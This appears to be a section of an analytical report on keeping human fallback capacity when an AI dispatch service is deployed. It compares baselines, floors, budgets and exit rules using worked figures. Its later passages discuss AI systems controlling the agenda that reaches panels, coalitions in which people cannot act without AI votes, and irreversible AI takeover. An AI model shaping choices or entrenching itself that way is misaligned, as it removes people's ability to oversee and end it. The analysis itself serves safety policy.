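The verifier could not copy SafeLife's sampling method, which takes successive states from one run. That works when patterns settle down or keep regrowing, because a long run then passes through the typical states. Skill loss is a trend, so sampling the years after the fifth would mix staff who could handle 32.8 calls with staff who could handle 10.7. The verifier would instead need many separate simulations, each stopped at the same date.

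Comparing the two distributions doesn't solve the pairing problem either. It can show that average output fell from 100 to 32.8, but not how often the gap between paired worlds exceeds 75.

### People and firms as sets of possibilities

A distribution still requires a probability for each kind of behaviour, and nobody may know how likely dispatchers are to resign or work overtime when the AI stops. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every one.

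At the dispatch centre, the set might run from mass resignation after withdrawal, which leaves output at 20, to heavy overtime, which brings it to 45. The verifier doesn't need to know which is more likely, but the specification has to state whether the same kind of staff appear in both worlds. If staff who work hard without AI also work hard after losing it, pairing their behaviour across the two worlds may be reasonable. But deployment itself may change how hard people try. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people skipped more problems after losing an AI assistant.

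Dalrymple and colleagues say the same method can be used for other highly complex systems. Rival firms are a natural example, and treating them this way removes most of the leniency of the competitor baseline. Suppose the set contains a rival that launches on the same day, a rival that launches a year later, and the possibility that no rival ever arrives. After five years, the dependency costs are 0, 8.2 and 67.2. The service has to pass in every case, so it is judged on the highest cost, 67.2, which is the same as under the inaction baseline. Adding a rival whose service would have survived the failure raises the highest cost to 87.2.

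If the specification required only that some possible rival make the cost acceptable, the supplier could choose a rival that launches on the same day and report a cost of zero, whether or not such a firm exists. If the specification requires every case to pass, the supplier can claim the lower cost of 8.2 only by giving evidence that rules out the other cases.

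## Limits on lost fallback capacity and combined baselines

Requiring a service to pass against every plausible rival closes a loophole in the competitor baseline. Specification writers can also set a minimum for fallback capacity, keep a running total of the capacity a service removes, apply several baselines at once, or ask the public what callers are owed. Researchers proposed parts of these rules for other purposes, and the dispatch figures illustrate their effect when a verifier applies them to dependency.

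### A floor of 75 calls an hour

A floor is the smallest fallback capacity that a specification accepts. Suppose the dispatch centre must always be able to handle 75 calls an hour without AI. Its staff can handle 80 after the AI has been in service for one year and 64 after two, so the centre meets the floor after one year but not after two. A floor catches a slow decline that would pass yearly comparisons, and a supplier can't weaken it by forecasting staff retirements or pointing to rival systems. The centre can also use a drill to check whether it meets the floor, without modelling a counterfactual.

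In this example the floor gives the same verdicts as the inaction baseline with a limit of 25, because 75 is 25 less than the 100 calls the staff could handle at the start. The floor fixes *B* permanently at 100 in the formula for dependency cost, so the starting state becomes the baseline even though the specification doesn't mention a baseline. Naiff and Goel drop the starting state early in their review of baselines, because holding the world to it would mean more stagnation than they think desirable.

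The hidden baseline causes problems when fallback capacity changes for reasons other than AI. Suppose staff shortages would have cut the centre's fallback capacity to 70 calls an hour even without AI. The centre falls below the floor whether or not it deploys the service. If the verifier blocks the service, the centre handles 70 calls an hour instead of 120 and is still below the floor. The verifier would even reject a service that coached the remaining staff to handle 74 calls an hour instead of 70.

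If the centre would have managed less than 75 alone, writers could lower the floor to that level. That would admit the coaching service, but the verifier would again have to forecast the world without AI, which the floor was meant to avoid.

A floor can also be based on something other than the starting state, such as peak demand. If life-threatening calls never exceed 55 an hour, a floor of 55 protects those callers regardless of how many calls the staff could once handle. With this floor, the service passes for two years and fails in the third, when capacity falls to 51.2. The floor protects these callers only if dispatchers can pick out the urgent calls without AI, a skill they might also lose.

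Another reason for a floor is that lost capacity may not be recoverable. In a model described by MIT, accurate AI answers discourage people from learning, and their learning sustains a community's general knowledge. The model has a tipping point at a critical stock of knowledge. Something similar could happen at the centre if retraining depends on experienced dispatchers as teachers. If too few remain once capacity drops below 40, a floor of 40 marks the point below which recovery fails. That floor would allow four years of service, but nobody knows where the threshold lies for real dispatchers.

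### Paying for practice

The centre can keep the AI and stay above a floor of 75 if its staff keep practising. Suppose a maintenance programme of unaided shifts and simulator training starts in the second year and holds capacity at 80. The programme takes away 8 of the 20 calls an hour that the service adds, so the yearly gain falls to 12 units (a unit is one call an hour for a year).

| After five years of service | No programme | With the programme |
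|---|---|---|
| Fallback capacity (calls an hour) | 32.8 | 80 |
| Total gain (units) | 100 | 68 |
| Total loss if the service then ends (units) | 261 | 30 |

The programme gives up 32 units of gain and avoids 231 units of loss if withdrawal happens at that point. The expected loss avoided exceeds the gain given up if the chance of withdrawal is above 32 / 231, or about 14%. With a 1% chance, the centre gives up about 280,000 calls to avoid an expected loss of about 20,000.

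A floor requires the programme in both cases because it doesn't depend on how likely withdrawal is. That may still be reasonable. If a call lost after withdrawal matters ten times as much as an extra call gained beforehand, the break-even chance of withdrawal drops to about 1.4%. A regulator who thinks the lost calls would include cardiac arrests has a good case for the floor even when the supplier looks reliable.

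The bigger assumption is that practice preserves skill, which the Polish colonoscopy study calls into question. A specification that required a set number of practice hours could pass a centre whose staff were losing skill. It should instead require a measured fallback capacity and let the centre decide how much practice that takes.

### Drills and backup systems

How often the centre measures capacity matters too. Suppose staff can handle 80 calls an hour in a drill and then get no practice. Their capacity would fall to about 76 after three months and 72 after six. Quarterly drills would therefore give the centre a chance to act before capacity fell below the floor, but twice-yearly drills would not.

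Some advocates of human fallback want institutions to show that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. This is a minimum standard that covers only a short period. It would expose a centre that has a manual procedure on paper but no one who has practised it. It is also practical, and managers and inspectors can understand it.

A short test can overstate the workload staff could sustain. Suppose dispatchers could raise their output by half for three days by cancelling leave and working double shifts. A centre with a fallback capacity of 50 calls an hour would then handle 75 and pass the test, but would drop back to 50 once the staff were exhausted. Withdrawal of the AI after a bankruptcy or a regulator's ban could last for months.

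Live drills also become more dangerous as dependency deepens. A centre with a capacity of 80 would handle 2,880 fewer calls over 72 hours than it would with the AI. After five years without practice, it would handle nearly 6,300 fewer. This gives managers a good reason to postpone the drill that would reveal the problem. They could use simulated calls instead, but these may not reproduce the pressure of a real failure.

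Automated vehicles have a similar need for fallback. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the main driving system satisfies a full specification in the situations its world model covers. A backup system satisfies a smaller specification, using a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Monitors check during the journey whether the main model's assumptions still hold, and trigger the backup when they predict a problem. There can be several levels of backup.

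The dispatch centre could copy this structure. The main specification might require the centre to handle 120 calls an hour with the AI running, and the smaller one might require the staff to answer every life-threatening call without AI, a data connection or a full shift. The weaker assumptions help because the event that stops the AI may also stop the phones. But unlike backup software, dispatchers lose abilities they don't use, so a proof that relies on people as the backup needs fresh evidence from drills.

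### Exit plans in European finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for suppliers of information technology that supports critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave a contract without disrupting their business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the continuity and quality of service to clients. They must also document, test and periodically review their exit plans.

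The financial firm that buys the service is responsible for planning. Regulators oversee the most important suppliers under a separate part of the law. In November 2025 they published the first list of critical suppliers, based on the registers of contracts that financial firms keep (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 suppliers listed include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*). The overseer's assessment of these suppliers includes whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, because a right to end a contract is of little use to customers who can't.

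DORA doesn't apply to ambulance dispatch, but its standard is still useful there. If leaving a supplier must not reduce the quality of service, the baseline is today's service, which handles 120 calls an hour. The staff alone could handle 100 calls an hour on the first day and only 32.8 after five years, so they would fail that test from the start. A second supplier who could take every call would pass it even after five years.

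The second supplier would satisfy the exit rule because DORA lets firms plan to transfer a service either to another supplier or back in-house. The rule protects firms well against depending on one supplier but much less against depending on AI. Before signing, firms must also consider whether a supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already rely on it or on closely connected suppliers. This should catch some shared failures, but it doesn't require firms to keep staff who could do the work without AI.

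The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2024* (2024) requires a separate exit plan for every contract for a critical or important function. Each plan must be realistic and feasible, and must allow for unforeseen and persistent interruptions and for unexpected termination. Firms must also keep enough skill to oversee the contracts effectively, which is a lower requirement than being able to replace the service. For example, a dispatch manager might be expert at reading the supplier's performance reports but unable to take an emergency call.

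DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier continues the service while the customer switches to another supplier or brings the work in-house. Even if dispatchers could retrain while the AI kept answering calls, adding their usual 10 calls an hour of capacity each year, they would need more than four years to get from 32.8 to 75 calls an hour. An ordinary contract seems unlikely to include a transition that long, and a bankrupt supplier may be unable to provide any transition.

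### A budget for lost capacity

A cumulative budget limits the total capacity that a service may remove, counting from a fixed date. Each year the verifier compares running the service with pausing it, as under the stepwise baseline, and adds the loss to a running total. At the dispatch centre, a budget of 25 allows one year of service, because a second year would bring the total to 36.

The budget catches small losses that add up. It is also fairer than a floor when staff numbers are falling anyway, because the budget counts only losses that a pause would have avoided. A centre already down to 70 could still deploy a service that did no further damage.

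Unlike the cost under the inaction baseline, the account never shrinks by itself. The centre that would lose 11% of its capacity a year without AI has a service that passes permanently under the inaction baseline. Under the budget, that service is charged 9, 7.2, 5.8 and 4.6 calls an hour in the first four years, and it fails in the fourth. The budget can still miss lock-in when retirements explain nearly all the decline. If capacity would have fallen by 15% a year anyway, the total charge approaches 25 calls an hour but never exceeds it.

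A permanent account would require the accounts office to give up its calculators, as the inaction baseline would. A regulator will probably want to start a new account at some point, and whenever one starts, the staff's capacity at that time counts as normal.

The table shows how much that choice matters, assuming that the verifier approves service in whole years, that the centre pauses the service once another year would exceed the budget, and that capacity holds steady during the pause.

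| When the account returns to zero | Years of service in the first ten | Capacity after five years | Capacity after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Every five years | 2 | 80 | 64 |
| Every two years | 8 | 51.2 | 16.8 |
| Every year | 10 | 32.8 | 10.7 |

If the baseline resets every year, the service is approved for all ten years, because no single year's loss reaches 25 calls an hour. If it resets every two years, the rule stops the service in the second year and again in the fourth. By the fifth year, the staff can handle only 64 calls an hour, so two more years of service would remove 23 calls an hour, which is within the new budget. The rule never stops the service after that, so it delays the decline by two years in total.

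A five-year reset slows the decline more but eventually fails for the same reason. Once capacity is down to 25 calls an hour, a new budget of 25 allows the staff to lose all of it. A budget that shrank with capacity would avoid this. If each account allowed a loss of a quarter of current capacity, every two-year period would permit one year of service, since a second year would bring the loss to 36%. Capacity would still decline, but more slowly.

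The regulator could instead refund the account when the centre restores capacity. This rewards recovery, but stopping and starting the whole service to earn the refund loses more than it gains. A year with the AI gains 20 units, while ending it and retraining for two years, until the staff are back at 100, loses 30. The maintenance programme does better because it prevents further losses while the AI keeps running.

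Naiff and Goel discuss a similar compromise in their review of baselines. An agent chooses a plan for a limited window, such as two years, and the whole plan, rather than each action, is compared with doing nothing throughout that window. The agent then has a reason to undo its own effects before the window closes. Naiff and Goel think this compromise may be desirable, since even unwanted offsetting probably does little damage over a short period.

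They also warn that the comparison misses effects that arrive after the window. Suppose the dispatch centre closes its training school in the last month of an account, when the staff can handle 80 calls an hour. Before the reset, the closure lowers that capacity by less than one call an hour. In the next account, the school is closed whether or not the service runs, so the closure's effect no longer counts. Over four years the closure alone would remove about 27 calls an hour, which is more than the budget. To catch this, the verifier has to project every new decision past the reset date and count the full loss in the account in which the decision was made.

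The starting date is as important as the reset. If a regulator opens the first account after a centre has used AI for five years, the centre can continue for six more years before it exhausts the budget. By then, its staff could handle fewer than 9 calls an hour. Opening accounts before the first deployment avoids this, but requires a record of capacity that many organisations may never have made.

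### The highest cost across baselines

A verifier unsure which baseline is right can calculate the cost under several and use the highest. Naiff and Goel suggest a rule of this form for disagreements between people. If *d*<sub>A</sub> is the impact of an action as person A measures it, and *d*<sub>B</sub> is the impact as B measures it, the cautious figure is

max(*d*<sub>A</sub>, *d*<sub>B</sub>).

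An act then counts as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. They expect people to agree more about impact than about whether an outcome is good. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland was impactful. Applying the rule to baselines extends it, and agreement is weaker there because one baseline can show a loss where another shows none.

The table applies the rule to three versions of the dispatch centre after five years, with all figures in calls an hour. In the last version, the service first raised the staff's capacity to 130 by coaching them, and an update then let it fall to 95 during the fifth year. The competitor is an ordinary rival that is one year behind, and the same failure would stop it too.

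| Centre | Inaction | Stepwise | Competitor | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual skill loss | 67.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 67.2 |
| Staff retiring at 15% a year anyway | 11.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Coached to 130, then down to 95 | 5 | 35 | −54.0 | 35 |

The combined rule catches everything that any of its baselines catches. With a limit of 25, it fails the usual centre, which the stepwise and competitor baselines would pass, and it fails the sudden drop, which the inaction baseline would pass. But it passes the centre with retiring staff, even though capacity there has fallen to 32.8, because every comparison world has lost skill too. A floor would catch that centre, so it is worth using a floor with a set of baselines. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such combinations by suggesting that developers may need several safety specifications.

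The rule is also the most restrictive. Adding a baseline can raise the largest shortfall but never lower it, so an opponent of the service can always look for another comparison that it fails, such as the rival that coaches staff to 110. Writers therefore need to decide which baselines to include, and require evidence for each, before anyone calculates a shortfall.

Errors in the estimates make the rule even stricter. Suppose a service's true loss is 22 under each of three baselines, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. A single estimate would exceed the limit of 25 about 27% of the time, and at least one of the three would exceed it about 62% of the time. The real effect would be smaller because the three calculations share an estimate of what staff can do after withdrawal, but a verifier should still allow for it.

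Naiff and Goel argue that overestimating impact is the safer mistake, since it reduces performance somewhat but prevents damage. This argument is less persuasive for emergency services, where refusing a system can mean that people die waiting for an ambulance.

For a centre that is already dependent, every option may fail. After five years of service, another year would leave the staff 73.8 calls an hour below the inaction baseline. Stopping now would leave them 67.2 below it, and they would stay more than 25 below it until their fifth year of retraining. The verifier rejects both choices, so the specification also needs a rule for comparing recovery plans. The rule might be to choose the plan that gets capacity above 75 soonest while the AI continues to cover urgent calls.

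### A default chosen by the public

The remaining fix is to let the public decide how much service callers should receive after a withdrawal. This makes the default a normative baseline, which counts losses that every supplier would have caused and rules out any service that leaves callers too far below the agreed level. This approach assumes that the people choosing the level understand the trade-off and can judge it independently of the system under review.

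That independence is hard to protect once the service is running. Suppose the default starts at 100, and every five years a public panel resets it to halfway between the previous default and the capacity its members see at the time. The service continues throughout on temporary permits because stopping it would be dangerous.

| Year of the panel | Fallback capacity | New default | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
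| 5 | 32.8 | 66.4 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 38.6 | 27.8 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 21.0 | 17.5 |

With a limit of 25, the service fails in years 5 and 10 and passes in year 15, when the staff can handle fewer than 4 calls an hour. The panel has gradually come to accept the loss without anyone misleading it.

Baum (2024) argues in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people can manipulate a society's combined values to bias the AI systems that adopt them. For example, a dispatch supplier could campaign to persuade residents that human dispatchers are obsolete, then cite the panel's low default as the will of the public.

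The AI can also influence the choice without having a vote. In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) call this agenda control, meaning that AI systems shape the alternatives that reach human decision-makers. If the panel relies on an AI system to draft its options, rebuilding the training school might never appear among them.

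Holding the vote before deployment would avoid these problems, but people would have to choose before seeing the benefits. A panel that met before pocket calculators spread might have insisted that every clerk keep up long division. If people later accept less fallback capacity, their answers alone won't show whether they have become dependent or have learned that they don't need the skill.

A better arrangement might keep the original default until a later panel votes to lower it. Before the vote, members would see the latest drill results and hear from centres that never adopted AI. This wouldn't remove the influence of dependency, but it would prevent the default from being lowered without a vote.

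### Excluding an end state

Some outcomes may be bad enough to rule out no matter what the comparison world looks like. Moon and Boudreaux try to identify such an outcome for human control over decisions. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can together settle a choice, and minimal if it would lose that power when any one member left. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

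To see what these measures detect, suppose five managers decide by majority whether to renew the dispatch contract. Any three can decide the vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all made up of people. The centre then gives some of the votes to AI systems.

| Votes held by people | Votes held by AI systems | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions that include AI |
|---|---|---|---|
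| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

People still hold a majority in the third row, but they can end the contract without AI support only if all three agree. In the last row, they can't end it without AI support. A specification could set the limit at the third row by requiring that people can always end the service without AI support. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as critical infrastructure.

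Their model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might never be able to reverse this. AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Boudreaux also says that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense even when thousands or millions of them leave nobody really deciding anything. The stepwise approvals at the dispatch centre follow the same pattern.

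An exclusion of this kind needs no baseline. Two developers couldn't excuse the end state by showing that either would have caused it alone, and no amount of extra service could outweigh it. But the model measures who decides, not what people can do. After five years, the dispatch managers might still hold all five votes but be unable to end the contract without leaving most emergency calls unanswered.

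A limit on dependency should therefore exclude any state in which people either cannot decide to end the service or cannot keep essential work going afterwards. Moon and Boudreaux similarly advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. Boudreaux says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to estimate how new AI models would affect human decisions. Drills would complement these audits, because an audit of votes can't measure how many calls the staff could handle without AI.

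Excluding only the end state would still permit large losses. If retraining stopped working below 40 calls an hour, a specification that excluded nothing else would allow four years of service and a fall from 100 to 41.0 calls an hour. The verifier would reject the AI only in the fifth year, when switching it off would already leave callers with about a third of the service they were used to.
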